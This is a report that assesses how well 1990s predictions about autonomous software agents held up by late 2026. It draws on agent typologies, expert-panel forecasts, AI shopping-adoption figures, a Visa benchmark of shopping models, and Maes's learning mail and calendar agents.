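# How well 1990s predictions about autonomous software agents held up

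## What a software agent was in the 1990s, and how the forecasts are judged here

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for its owner over time without step-by-step instructions. Research on such programs goes back to the late 1970s. In the mid-1990s the idea spread from laboratories to companies and newspapers. Researchers, businesspeople and journalists predicted that agents would soon sort their owners' mail, search the Internet, shop, haggle and trade with one another. Some also warned that fraud would follow.

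Eight of those forecasts can be checked against what had happened by late 2026. They concern an expert panel's dates for agent use, personal assistants that learn by watching their user, programs that travel to the shop's computer, a common language for agents, price comparison, haggling, automatic pricing, and trust between traders who never meet. Some forecasters correctly predicted what would happen but not when, while others were wrong about how it would be done. These errors have different consequences for anyone who now plans around forecasts about AI agents.

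### Seven kinds of agent

*Software Agents* (Nwana, 1996), written at BT Laboratories, the research arm of the British telephone company, is the most useful survey of what was then called agent research. Nwana rated the chance of a consensus definition at "nil". When he had to give one, he defined an agent as a component of software or hardware that can accomplish tasks on behalf of its user. He then listed the kinds of agent, which he thought was more informative.

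Nwana started from three attributes. Autonomy means the program works without human guidance and takes the initiative. Cooperation means it can deal with other agents, and perhaps with people, through a shared language. Learning means it improves with experience. A program with only one of these attributes did not count as an agent. He excluded expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a problem, because most ran on their own but neither cooperated nor learned. He then added mobility, style of reasoning and role, and arrived at seven types of agent.

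| Type | What sets it apart | Example from the period |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative agent | Works on its own and negotiates with other agents | Carnegie Mellon University's system for hosting visitors |
| Interface agent | Works on its own and learns from its user | Open Sesame!, which learned a Macintosh user's routines and offered to take them over |
| Mobile agent | Moves itself, with its data, from one computer to another and continues there | Programs in Telescript, a language from the company General Magic |
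| Information agent | Finds and manages material from across the Internet | The University of Washington's Internet Softbot |
| Reactive agent | Responds to its surroundings without an internal model of them | Pengi, which played a video game on tactics its designers had built in |
| Hybrid agent | Combines two or more of these designs | InteRRaP, which its makers tried out on simulated forklift robots |
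| Smart agent | Acts alone, cooperates and learns, all equally well | None existed |

One reviewer objected that the list mixes what agents do with the technology inside them. Nwana mostly disagreed, but he admitted that he had traded accuracy for clarity.

The Carnegie Mellon system illustrates what a good agent could do. When a visitor was due, it looked up the person's interests and employer in online sources, searched the staff databases for suitable hosts, and messaged the hosts' calendar agents to find out who was willing to meet the visitor and when. It e-mailed hosts who had no calendar agent. The system collated the replies, booked rooms, drew up a schedule and prompted the organiser for corrections. Nwana thought this pretty smart, but he stressed that it and most similar systems were demonstrators, and that turning them into usable products would be harder than building them.

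### A label for almost anything

Outside the laboratories, the word "agent" covered much more. In *Intelligent Software Agents on the Internet*, a thesis from the mid-1990s, Hermans listed the agents that large numbers of people used. He put "the well-known wizards" first, meaning the guides that pop up in a word processor and lead the user through tasks such as making a table. He also counted mail programs that act on rules the user has set in advance. In *Credits and Background* (1996), Matthew Gray described the program he wrote in 1993 to crawl the Web and collect site addresses as the first automated Web "agent". Nwana had already heard of "compression agents" that were simply disk compressors, and he predicted that many vendors would falsely claim to sell agents. That forecast held up. Three years later, in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, Nwana and Ndumu found that many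 of the agent start-ups' products were only meta-search engines, which pass a query to several search engines and merge the answers.

Researchers had trouble defining "agent". Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguished a weak notion from a strong one. An agent in the weak sense runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative. An agent in the strong sense is also described in terms normally reserved for people, such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings feared that without some discussion of its meaning, "agent" would become a "noise" term.

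*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compared ten definitions of an agent and tested several on a payroll program. The definition in the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, required only that an agent perceive its environment and act on it. If taking input is perceiving and producing output is acting, every program qualifies. Franklin and Graesser proposed that an agent must also act over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect what it will sense later. The payroll program fails this test because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker that runs on request also fails, though one that corrects text as the user types might pass. Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that a thermostat passes too.

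### Why 1994, and who was forecasting

Nwana and Ndumu date the fashion for software agents to around 1994 and connect it with the World Wide Web. *Web Growth Summary* (Gray 1996) lists 623 Web sites in December 1993 and 10,022 a year later. Over the same year, the Web's share of traffic on the main American Internet backbone rose from 2.2 to 16.0 per cent. The Web soon held far more information than people could easily find. The search engines of the day matched single keywords. In Hermans's example, someone looking for an "information broker" would also get introductory information about stock brokers. A software assistant tailored to its user and able to search day and night seemed the obvious remedy.

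Several publications on agents appeared around the same time. Communications of the ACM (1994), the magazine of the main American computing society, carried fifteen pieces on agents in July, including a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and an article by Donald Norman on how people might deal with agents. The consultancy Ovum published a report with a forecast of the agent market's size, and the computer magazine *Byte* ran a long feature.

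Many of the forecasts from those years survive in Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, a collection of more than 4,200 statements from 1990 to 1995 that Janna Anderson and 65 students compiled in 2003. It includes forecasts from journalists and from university researchers such as Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who told *Wired* that agents were the only way people would cope with the complexity of the online world. Start-ups such as General Magic and the large firms that Nwana listed as working on agents, including IBM, Apple, AT&T and Microsoft, had products to sell, and market analysts sold the forecasts themselves.

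Some of the press doubted agents too, although Nwana complained that the only doubters were the people doing the real research. In a 1994 entry from Elon University, Steve Steinberg of *Wired* put agents on the magazine's "Hype List", blamed General Magic for the revival, and recalled that database companies had ruined themselves in the 1980s by promising that customers could type questions in plain English. Researchers sometimes exaggerated as well. Nwana, who wanted his colleagues to stop overselling, also wrote that an information-based organisation that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri".

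### Then and now

A 1990s agent ran on rules that a programmer or user had written, or on learning within one narrow task, such as which messages its owner opens first. To use a Web page, it needed a small program that located the price or timetable on that page, and it had to learn the page again when the layout changed. Nwana and Ndumu listed requests that virtually no agent of 1999 could meet, such as summarising the mail from Bob and presenting it when the owner had a free quarter of an hour, or compiling a report on six competitors' financial results from online sources within a budget of £400. Language-model agents, which appeared in the 2020s, have the same purpose but are built almost entirely differently. A large language model chooses the steps and uses tools such as a browser. Because the model has learned from an enormous body of text, it can accept the request about Bob as worded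 and read an unfamiliar page without a program written for that page.

### Verdicts

To judge a forecast, we need to know exactly what the forecaster claimed, by what date, by what mechanism, and what obstacle they saw. The date is easy to get wrong. In May 1994, David Bennahum wrote in *The Economist* (excerpted by Elon University) that "in a decade or so" people might be as likely to meet a program on their network as a person. He also expected agents to deal with other agents and pool their work, but only in "the long term", so it would be unfair to judge that prediction by what had happened by 2004.

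The obstacle a forecaster named matters because it shows what they understood. Norman thought the main difficulties would be social. Nwana thought the technical ones were severe as well, and also raised questions of law and liability, such as who pays if an agent runs up a huge credit card bill. A forecaster who named the difficulty that later blocked progress deserves some credit, even if the predicted date was badly wrong.

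Each forecast then gets one of five verdicts:

- Held: the predicted thing came by roughly the predicted means and at roughly the predicted time.
- Right but late: it came by roughly the predicted means, but well after the predicted date.
- Right outcome by another mechanism: people got what the forecaster promised, through means the forecaster did not name.
- Wrong: the outcome did not come, whether or not anybody built the means.
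- Undecided: the evidence up to late 2026 does not settle the matter, or the claim is too vague to test.

A forecast that came true later than predicted is a timing failure. A forecast is a mechanism failure if the outcome came by means the forecaster did not name, or if somebody built the predicted means and the outcome did not follow. Forecasts that miss both the date and the means count as mechanism failures, because the predicted means still have not arrived.

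Hermans's forecast is an example of a timing failure. He expected the first agents that could understand any written request in ordinary language, and ask the user about anything ambiguous, in about 2000. Programs that do this reached the general public with the chatbots of the early 2020s, about two decades late. This report judges the mechanism of a forecast only as the forecaster described it, at the level of detail the forecaster chose. Hermans described a written request and a clarifying question, so he got the mechanism right even though he did not foresee large language models. Hardly anyone in the 1990s foresaw them, and if the underlying technique counted, almost no forecast could be classed as merely late.

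One example of a mechanism failure is a forecast by Bob Johnson, an analyst at the market research firm Dataquest, whom Hermans quotes. Johnson said that agents were going to be "the only way to search the Internet", because no amount of organising could keep pace with its growth. The Internet grew as he expected, but people searched it with central search engines, above all Google, which keep one index for everybody and rank the pages in it. Hermans had listed the faults of search engines and, for each, the advantage of a personal agent, but improving the engines proved easier than replacing them.

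### Two difficulties

Whether Johnson's forecast came true depends on how broadly "agent" is defined. Every large search engine relies on a crawler, and Gray had called his own crawler an agent. By that usage, agents did become the way to search the Internet and Johnson was right. But a definition that loose would make nearly any prediction from the period correct, since wizards, mail rules and thermostats were all agents to somebody. Counting only Nwana's smart agents would be too strict, because a program that did everything its forecaster promised could still fail for not learning. This report therefore gives a forecast two verdicts where the definition changes the result. The strict reading requires a program that pursues its owner's goal over time without step-by-step instructions, and the loose reading accepts whatever sellers of the 1990s called an agent.

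The other difficulty is that the surviving forecasts are not a random sample. Elon University's researchers listed 200 "Internet personalities" and searched for their names in books, periodicals and databases, taking predictions from nearly 500 publications. They did this in 2003, when it was already known who had become important. They acknowledge that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who both wrote whole books of predictions, are somewhat over-represented. They still considered the sample representative, which seems too generous because the search began with well-known names. They did not mark any statement as accurate or mistaken.

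Forecasts also survive because somebody has a use for them. Elon University records a 1990 prediction by the futurist Daniel Burrus of "the growth of electronic agents by the late 1990s". It gives no quantity, so it could hardly have failed. The students found it on Burrus's own website, under the title "Accurate Technology Predictions". Failed forecasts survive because they are funny. New Statesman (2016) retold Tim Berners-Lee's 1995 hope that his daughter would one day find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet, and referred readers to the Elon collection for similar predictions.

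The eight cases are biased towards forecasts that left enough papers, products and sales figures to check. Counting the hits and misses among them would therefore be a poor way to judge how good 1990s forecasters were in general. The cases are better evidence of how forecasts about agents go wrong.

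## A 1995 expert survey that put dates on agent use

Peter Janca's forecasts about agents had dates exact enough to check, while many others had no date or one as loose as "in a decade or so". In May 1995 Janca published *Pragmatic Application of Information Agents* with the market research firm BIS Strategic Decisions. It drew on a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Hermans based much of the last part of his 1996 thesis on Janca's results and added dates for things Janca's panel had apparently not covered.

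The experts are hard to identify. In the chapter that sets out the forecasts, Hermans calls them only "Delphi Process respondents" and doesn't say who they were or how many took part. The remarks he quotes sound as if they came from people in the software business. One complained that the industry was better at delivering difficult technology than at making it approachable. Another thought agents were the wrong tool for protecting personal data because encryption already did that job. The respondents were evidently not all enthusiasts, but a panel recruited for a market report on agents probably included few people who thought agents were unimportant.

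Hermans attributes the forecasts about what users would think and buy to Janca's survey. He doesn't attribute those about search, language and network traffic to it, so this report treats them as his own. He describes all his dates as "rather good guesses than hard facts".

| Forecast | Whose | Due | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of PC users find agents helpful and say they have used one | Janca's panel | 1997 | Held on the loose reading; undecided on the strict one, and late at best |
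| Software searches as well as a research librarian | Hermans | 1998 | Right but late |
| Agents make more Internet traffic than people | Hermans | About 2000 | Wrong on the strict reading; undecided on the loose one |
| Agents understand any written request, and ask when it is ambiguous | Hermans | 2000 | Right but late |
| Agents resolve the ambiguity from a model of the user | Hermans | 2005 at the earliest | Held, but hard to get wrong |
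| A tenth of users regard security and privacy as solved | Janca's panel | 1999–2000 | Undecided |
| A quarter of users trust an agent to find products for them | Janca's panel | 2000 | Right but late |
| A quarter of users let an agent anticipate their needs, choose and buy | Janca's panel | About 2005 | Undecided, and at least 21 years late |

### Helpful agents, and what they would sell for

The panel expected computer users to have at least heard of agents by the end of 1996, and a quarter of them to find agents personally helpful a year later. Hermans allowed that these people might only mean the wizards in their word processors. If wizards count, almost nothing new had to happen, because they were already in wide use and Hermans reported that people took to them eagerly. Although that report is an impression rather than a count, it is enough to say that the forecast held on this loose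 reading.

On the strict reading, the panel missed its date, since virtually no agent of 1999 could even summarise its owner's mail on request. Whether the forecast has come true since then is less clear. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that 72 per cent of 2,065 American consumers had used an AI assistant, but that could include people who had only asked a chatbot for a recipe, which is not using an agent in the strict sense.

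The same vagueness makes it impossible to score Ovum's forecast of the agent market. In *Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software* (1994), Ovum estimated the sales of agent software and products by 2000. Five years later Nwana and Ndumu wrote that Ovum had "wildly speculated". Any revenue total for 2000 depends on which products count, so a forecast without a list of products is hard to prove wrong. A loose definition would include disk compressors sold as "compression agents" and part of the price of a word processor with a built-in wizard, though no company's accounts show how much revenue came from the wizard. Under a strict definition, there was very little to sell.

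### Search and ordinary language

Hermans expected that in 1998 software would search as well as a research librarian, and that it would have a significant number of users by about 2000. He thought it would search by concept instead of keyword, and he pointed to the Infoseek Guide search engine as an early example. His date was wrong, as Nwana and Ndumu still listed a report on six competitors' finances among the things agents could not do in 1999. Language-model agents now take on this kind of work by interpreting the question, searching by meaning, reading what they find and writing it up. That is close to what Hermans described, about a quarter of a century late. This verdict is a judgement, because nobody in the 1990s specified how to score software against a librarian.

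Hermans's forecast about written requests came true about two decades late. He also thought it would take until 2005 at the earliest before agents could clear up an ambiguous request in ordinary language themselves, using the user's preferences and a stored model of the user. This forecast could fail only if agents managed it sooner, and they did not. Even so, Hermans deserves some credit for seeing that parsing a sentence is easier than working out what the person wants, which shopping agents still have trouble doing.

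### Traffic on the Internet

Hermans expected systems of many cooperating agents to reach the market in 1998 or 1999, and agents to generate more Internet traffic than people soon afterwards. On the strict reading, agents had still not overtaken people on shopping sites by late 2026. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic. Some of that traffic was probably people clicking through from a chatbot, so the agents' own share would be smaller. According to *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026), the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, after the release of consumer agents such as Instinct and Meta's Muse, but agents still made up a small part of the total.

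On the loose reading, which counts every search crawler and price-collecting script as an agent, whether Hermans was right depends on the unit of measurement. He did not say whether he meant visits, requests or the amount of data. A crawler makes many small requests, while a person watching a film makes far fewer but moves much more data.

### Security and privacy as "solved problems"

The panel predicted that by 1999 or 2000 about a tenth of users would regard five problems with agents as solved: ease of use, security, privacy, training and support, and "continuity", meaning that users know that an agent they sent out made its journey and can rely on its report. About a year later, the same users would also regard overload as solved, meaning that an agent could cope when too many requests arrived at once.

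This forecast is about what users believe, so it could easily come true without the problem being solved. Nobody seems to have polled users in Janca's terms in the 2020s. The closest figures come from Chain Store Age's *Visa*, a report on a survey by the payment company, in which 27 per cent of American consumers were comfortable letting AI spend money on its own without limits. These people presumably do not worry much about security, which suggests that the tenth of users the panel predicted now exists. But they may simply be willing to take the risk, so the forecast remains undecided.

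Janca also asked when users would rely on agents for the complete security of their personal information. Some respondents said in ten to twenty-five years. Others said never, because people would always invent ways around new protections. The latest predicted date, 2020, has passed, and users still do not rely on agents for this.

### Finding products

Janca's panel predicted that by 2000, a quarter of users would trust an agent to search the network for suitable products. They might even let it buy, though probably not a car or a house. Within about ten years, a quarter would let an agent anticipate what they needed, find it and pay for it.

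People now widely use AI to look for products. Wahba reported in November 2026 that 54 per cent of American adults had used it for at least one shopping task. BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026* gives 47 per cent, from a poll that Visa dates to October 2025. According to the National Retail Federation, an American trade body, 59 per cent of shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Thanksgiving weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*).

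The share of people who use AI to look for products therefore passed a quarter by October 2025 at the latest, which means the forecast came true up to 25 years after the panel's date. This use matches most of what the panel described, because the program searches and the user relies on what it finds, although asking a chatbot about televisions is arguably less than sending an agent to search the shops.

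### How late is the purchase forecast?

The forecast about buying is harder to judge, because three reasonable measures lead to three different verdicts.

| Measure | Latest figure | Verdict if this were the test |
|---|---|---|
| People who say they trust generative AI with payments | 23 per cent, May 2026 | Right, 21 years late |
| People who have used AI for a shopping task | 54 per cent, reported November 2026 | Right but late, and passed before October 2025 |
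| Agents' share of the money spent | About 0.05 per cent, end of November 2026 | Wrong so far |

Several newspaper articles, including Wahba's, reported the 23 per cent in November 2026, but it comes from a survey that the Harris Poll carried out for Visa on 26–28 May. About 1,030 people answered the payment question for each name tested, which gives a random error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, so 23 per cent is within the margin of error of the panel's quarter. Ten years from Janca's report of May 1995 is May 2005, so by this measure the forecast came true 21 years late, or 20 years late counting from Hermans's thesis.

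The level of trust people report in a poll depends heavily on the wording, though. In the same survey, Bacudo reports, 61 per cent said they would trust Visa to manage an agent's payments. In the survey that Chain Store Age covered, 38 per cent were comfortable with AI completing a purchase. Visa paid for this research, sells payment services for agents and ranked as the most trusted brand, so the 61 per cent deserves more caution than the 23 per cent. None of these questions covered an agent that anticipates its owner's needs, which was part of the forecast.

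In the 54 per cent figure, comparing prices or asking for gift ideas counts as a shopping task, even if the person then pays in the usual way. The figure is therefore good evidence for the panel's forecast about finding products, but almost none for its forecast about buying them.

Records of actual orders come closest to what the panel predicted, because "allow" describes something people do. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites figures from the payment processor Stripe showing that agents placed $20 million in orders through it from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. The agent orders equal one dollar in 2,000 of that total, and their share of 2026 payments would be slightly lower if Stripe's total grew.

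The Chinese commentator 25号观察 (2026) gives a higher estimate in *美国黑五消费*, with agents accounting for 0.4 per cent of online transactions and 0.2 per cent of their value. These figures are doubtful because they don't fit the same article's average order values, which are about $217 for agent orders and $98 for ordinary ones. At those averages, 0.4 per cent of transactions should make up about 0.9 per cent of the value, not 0.2.

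The forecast was about people, so even a perfect count of orders would not quite test it. If a quarter of shoppers each gave an agent one order in a hundred, agents would place only 0.25 per cent of orders, but the panel would be right. The Stripe figure is too small for the forecast to be right in this way. The fraud-prevention company Forter put the average agent order of the season at $218. At that price, $20 million is about 92,000 orders. A quarter of American adults is more than 65 million people, roughly 700 times as many. Stripe handles only part of online trade, and some people who let an agent buy things may not have done so that weekend, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

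At best, then, the forecast got only the timing wrong. It is rated undecided rather than wrong because agents that can buy with little guidance now exist, and people have only just begun to use them.

### Fast growth from almost nothing

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which follows orders across the company's network of shops, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders in the last days of November 2026 as in the peak season of 2025. Agent orders at the end of November were also 16 times those in the first week of September. These multiples are less impressive because they start from a small base. Before 2026, BetaNews reported Visa's announcement that it and its partners had completed "hundreds" of real purchases by agents.

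The sixteenfold rise in three months is a poor basis for a forecast because, as 25号观察 points out, a tiny base, the launch of new products and better detection all inflate such growth rates. Meta introduced Muse in September, and by the last week of November it was placing 53 per cent of agent orders on Forter's network, a boost that won't be repeated. If agents kept up the pace of four doublings every three months, they would complete the nine or so doublings from 0.05 per cent of spending to a quarter by the summer of 2027. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called the technology three months old and said that people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

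Forter's data also show that agents increasingly check out through shops' ordinary web pages. Muse, Grok and Instinct fill in the forms there as a person would, which requires no special arrangement with the shop. ChatGPT and Google's agent use a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which the shop hands its checkout to the agent. Ordinary pages took 15 per cent of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80 per cent in the week of 23 November. Total agent orders rose so much that protocol orders probably grew about fourfold over the same months, but orders through ordinary pages grew far faster.

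OpenAI has kept adding ways to pay. Wahba reports that in November 2026 it introduced Wallet, which connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits its owner sets. Customers of the American retailer Target can describe an occasion to ChatGPT, get product ideas and buy the items in a single checkout. Wallet came out only weeks before the holiday weekend, so it is too early to tell whether it will change the figures.

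### Visa's test of 22 models

People may have good reason to keep doing their own buying. In November 2026, Visa published a test of 22 AI models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal-care appliance. The customer in each task does not state every requirement at the start, so the model has to get the rest through conversation, then buy something suitable, or nothing if nothing fits. A lucky guess does not count, because the model must have gathered enough information to justify its choice.

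The models passed 57.2 per cent of their attempts, with the best passing 82.2 per cent and the worst 28.9 per cent. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, a Taiwanese news report by 蘇 (2026), gives a slightly later version of the results, with an average of 56.6 per cent, and describes one of the tasks. A customer wants a new television, and mentions a brand that friends recommended and a membership with another company. The model has to ask about the customer's budget, the video formats they need and whether the television must be good for games.

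Asking questions made a large difference. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 68 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the five that uncovered the fewest. Price mattered less, with the five most expensive models to run passing 65 per cent of the time and the five cheapest 50 per cent. So most models can now hold the conversation that Hermans expected in 2000, but many stop asking too soon.

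Each model tried each task three times and passed all three in only 33 per cent of cases. If each attempt had independently had a 56.6 per cent chance of success, the figure would have been about 18 per cent. Success therefore depended partly on the model and the task, but an owner whose agent had shopped well once could not count on it to do so again. The model bought something in 53 per cent of failed attempts, or about 23 per cent of all attempts. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by chance, since a model also failed if it bought before it had enough information.

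The test measures whether a model chooses well, but the 1990s panel worried more about whether people would find agents easy and safe to use. The test does not cover checkout or payment, which Visa plans to add.

### Why people look with agents but seldom buy with them

Unreliable choices are one explanation for the gap between looking and buying. Another is that buying was never much of a chore. 25号观察 argues that online shops had already made payment quick, and that people spend their time gathering information and deciding. An agent that helps with the decision has provided most of its value before anyone pays. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that people were adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). The size of agents' orders also fits this explanation.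 Forter's average was $509 for travel and $119 for food delivery, and a trip takes far more planning than a meal.

Hermans expected very small payments to push people into delegating to agents. He thought safe ways to make these payments would arrive within about a year, and that websites would then charge a few cents per page. He expected that weighing the value of so many pages against their cost would be too complicated for a person, so by about 2000 people would have agents do it. Instead, publishers mostly gave their pages away and sold advertising, so readers had no such costs to weigh. Hermans also expected that sellers who disliked easy comparison would be too weak to hold agents back.

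He was more cautious about users than about technology. He wrote that demand for a new technology usually lags a few years behind its availability, and that people would adopt agents for their convenience, not because they were agents. One member of Janca's panel thought that a few good applications handling data people cared about would trigger adoption. The jump in orders after the release of Muse three decades later looks much like what that panelist described.

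Some of Janca's respondents rejected the purchase forecast and were sure that users would never let an agent buy goods for them. They were wrong about "never", as the $20 million in orders shows, but they were much closer to the truth about 2005 than the rest of the panel. Many people still feel as these respondents expected. In the survey covered by Chain Store Age, six in ten American consumers would not let AI spend any amount without their approval.

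## Personal assistants that learn by watching their user

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory thought people would grow to trust an agent that learned much as a new secretary does. It should start out knowing almost nothing, watch its user work, and take over tasks only as its guesses improved. "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", her July 1994 article in *Communications of the ACM*, included a forecast to go with this theory.

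Maes argued against direct manipulation, in which the user points at things on the screen and starts every step. In a passage from Elon University's collection, she wrote that it "will have to change if untrained users are to make effective use" of future computers and networks. She expected it to give way to computers that would start tasks themselves and have information about their users. According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, lecture notes on her article, she considered the range of possible tasks virtually unlimited. Her examples included sorting mail and choosing music.

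In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, Maes said she suspected that her mail agent would become a product within two years. She doubted that anyone would ever build agents that had common sense and understood why people do things, so her own would stick to repetitive, predictable tasks. Elon University also records that she wanted to keep users in control, "or at least always give them the impression they are in ...".

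Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the Media Laboratory, went further in a *Wired* column that year. He predicted that agents would browse the Net for most people, and that almost as few people would browse it themselves as used libraries in 1995. He gave no date. In *Less Is More*, a chapter of his book *Being Digital*, he compared the ideal agent to a well-trained English butler, who recognises callers, knows when to disturb his employer, and may even tell a white lie on his behalf.

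### How the agent decided what to do

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, proposed that an assistant should program itself by watching what its user did. In one existing approach, users wrote the assistant's rules themselves, which meant they had to notice when a rule would help, write it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. In the other, specialists built in knowledge about the task, which took a huge amount of work and left the assistant unable to adapt. Maes and Kozierok said that for their approach the work had to be repetitive, or there would be nothing to learn, and had to differ between users, or the maker could build the same behaviour into every copy.

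As an example of their method, suppose a message arrives from a gardening club's mailing list. The numbers below are illustrative.

The agent has stored every earlier message as a list of features, such as the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line and whether the user replied. It has also stored what the user did with each message. To measure how far the new message is from each old one, it multiplies the difference in each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Two senders count as similar if the user has tended to treat their mail alike, and a feature gets a large weight if it has predicted the user's actions well.

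Take an old message from the same list. The list is identical, so it adds nothing to the distance. The senders differ by 0.4 with a weight of 2, which adds 0.8. The subject lines differ by 0.6, also with a weight of 2, which adds 1.2. The total distance is 2. The agent does this for the whole memory and keeps the five nearest messages:

| Past message | Distance from the new one | What the user did |
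|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Filed it under "Garden" |
| B | 2.5 | Filed it under "Garden" |
| C | 4 | Deleted it |
| D | 4 | Filed it under "Garden" |
| E | 5 | Filed it under "Garden" |

The agent then scores each action by adding up 1 divided by each distance, so closer matches count for more. Filing scores 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 1.35 and deleting scores 1/4 = 0.25, so the agent predicts that the user will file the message.

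Next it works out how confident to be:

confidence = (1 − (distance to the nearest match for the predicted action ÷ number of such matches) ÷ (distance to the nearest match for any other action ÷ number of such matches)) × share of the five that are reasonably close

"Reasonably close" means within a fixed maximum distance, and only matches within it count. If all five qualify, the confidence is (1 − (2 ÷ 4) ÷ (4 ÷ 1)) × 5/5 = 0.875. This is a rule of thumb, not a probability, so the agent would not necessarily be right seven times out of eight.

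The agent then compares its confidence with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists what it did in a report. Below both, it does nothing. The user sets the thresholds separately for each action. If the do-it threshold for filing is 0.8, a confidence of 0.875 is enough for the agent to file the gardening message itself. The same user might set the do-it threshold for deleting at 0.95, because deleting is harder to undo. The agent would then only suggest a deletion at 0.875.

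Confidence is much lower for an unfamiliar message. If only two of the five nearest earlier messages are reasonably close, one that was filed (distance 6) and one that was deleted (distance 8), the confidence is (1 − 6/8) × 2/5 = 0.1, and the agent makes no suggestion.

The agent stores whatever the user finally does as a new example. Users can also teach it directly, for instance by making up a message from a particular person and dragging it into a folder. Because the agent keeps the examples instead of turning them into general rules, it can justify a suggestion by showing similar earlier messages. Maes and Kozierok expected this to build trust, since users would gradually learn how the agent made its decisions. They had taken seriously a warning from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, that an agent that was sophisticated from the start would leave people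 feeling they had lost control.

### What the prototypes showed

The most detailed results are for meeting scheduling. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, tested seven calendar agents on several months of invitations. Each agent described a situation by 32 features, which the researchers had chosen by hand, and predicted whether its user would accept, decline or ask for another time. The first five predictions were essentially random. After that, mistakes became much rarer, and the agents' confidence rose for correct predictions but stayed low for wrong ones. The agents also negotiated two meeting times for the whole group. Everyone could accept both, although the second was inconvenient for two people.

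The researchers invented these users, modelling most of them on colleagues. They gave each one a timetable and preferences, then chose responses to fit. The experiment therefore showed that the method could find patterns the researchers had put there, but not that it could find them in a real person's calendar. Maes and Kozierok admitted that real users would be less consistent and that the agents would learn from them more slowly. In 1993 they were only starting to test the calendar agent in their own office and had not yet tested the mail agent with real users.

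By 1995 the mail agent, Maxims, worked with the mail program Eudora on ordinary Macintoshes and PCs, and showed its suggestions in an extra column, according to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*. That was close to a product, so Maes's two-year forecast was plausible. But even a polished agent that learns by imitating its user can do only what the user has already done, and it is least confident in unusual situations, where people often most want help.

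### Bob, the paper clip and Firefly

The first assistants to reach large numbers of people had little to do with Maes's method. Microsoft Bob, released in 1995, replaced the usual desktop with a cartoon house where animated characters gave advice. Shneiderman called it a failed product in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a published debate with Maes. The Office Assistant, best known as a talking paper clip, arrived with Office 97 and interrupted people to offer help. It annoyed so many of them that Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and later removed it. Horvitz (1999), a Microsoft researcher, listed the usual faults of agents in interfaces: they guessed badly at what users wanted, acted at the wrong moment, took too little account of the downsides of acting, and gave people too few chances to guide or correct them.

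The paper clip relied mainly on Microsoft's built-in rules and kept no lasting record of its user's habits, so its failure is weak evidence against learning by watching. It is better evidence against a forecast Maes made in "Intelligent Software", a 1995 article for *Scientific American*. She predicted that people would speak or gesture to agents, and that agents would appear on the screen as "living" entities with animated faces. When Shneiderman read that sentence aloud in the debate, Maes replied that it came from her group's separate work on animated characters, though the article plainly applies it to software agents. By then she agreed with Shneiderman that the most successful agents were more or less invisible.

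Maes's group had more success with agents that learned from other people. HOMR, a music recommendation service on the Web, surveyed each user, found the users with the most similar tastes, and recommended what they liked. This method, called collaborative filtering, still looks for nearest neighbours, but among other people instead of in the user's own past. Maes told the website Edge that such agents need not be smart at all, because they pass on the intelligence of people who have already solved the same problem.

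A company that Maes co-founded sold the technique commercially as Firefly, and Microsoft bought the company in 1998. Shneiderman, who disliked most agents, praised Firefly in the debate and predicted that collaborative filtering would become important in many fields. Online shops, music services and video sites did come to depend on it. These systems watch their users far more closely than Maxims did, but what they learn from one person is useful mainly because they can compare it with data from millions of others.

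Voice assistants came next, with Apple's Siri in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014. Both debaters had doubted that speech would be widely useful. Shneiderman argued that speaking, unlike pointing, takes up the short-term memory people need for solving problems. He expected speech to suit disabled users and people whose hands or eyes were busy. Maes largely agreed, and gave driving as an example. People often used voice assistants in cars and kitchens, mostly for simple commands such as setting a timer or playing a song. The assistants handled requests their makers had prepared them for, and learned little from watching their users.

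### From one user's habits to everybody's text

Language-model assistants learn in the opposite order from Maes's agents, which began with almost no knowledge and picked up skills from one person. A large language model learns from other people's text first, so it can write a reply or plan a trip for a new user. It then learns a comparatively small amount about that user from saved notes or the conversation so far. Maes had dismissed this order in 1995, when she said that agents with common-sense knowledge might never exist.

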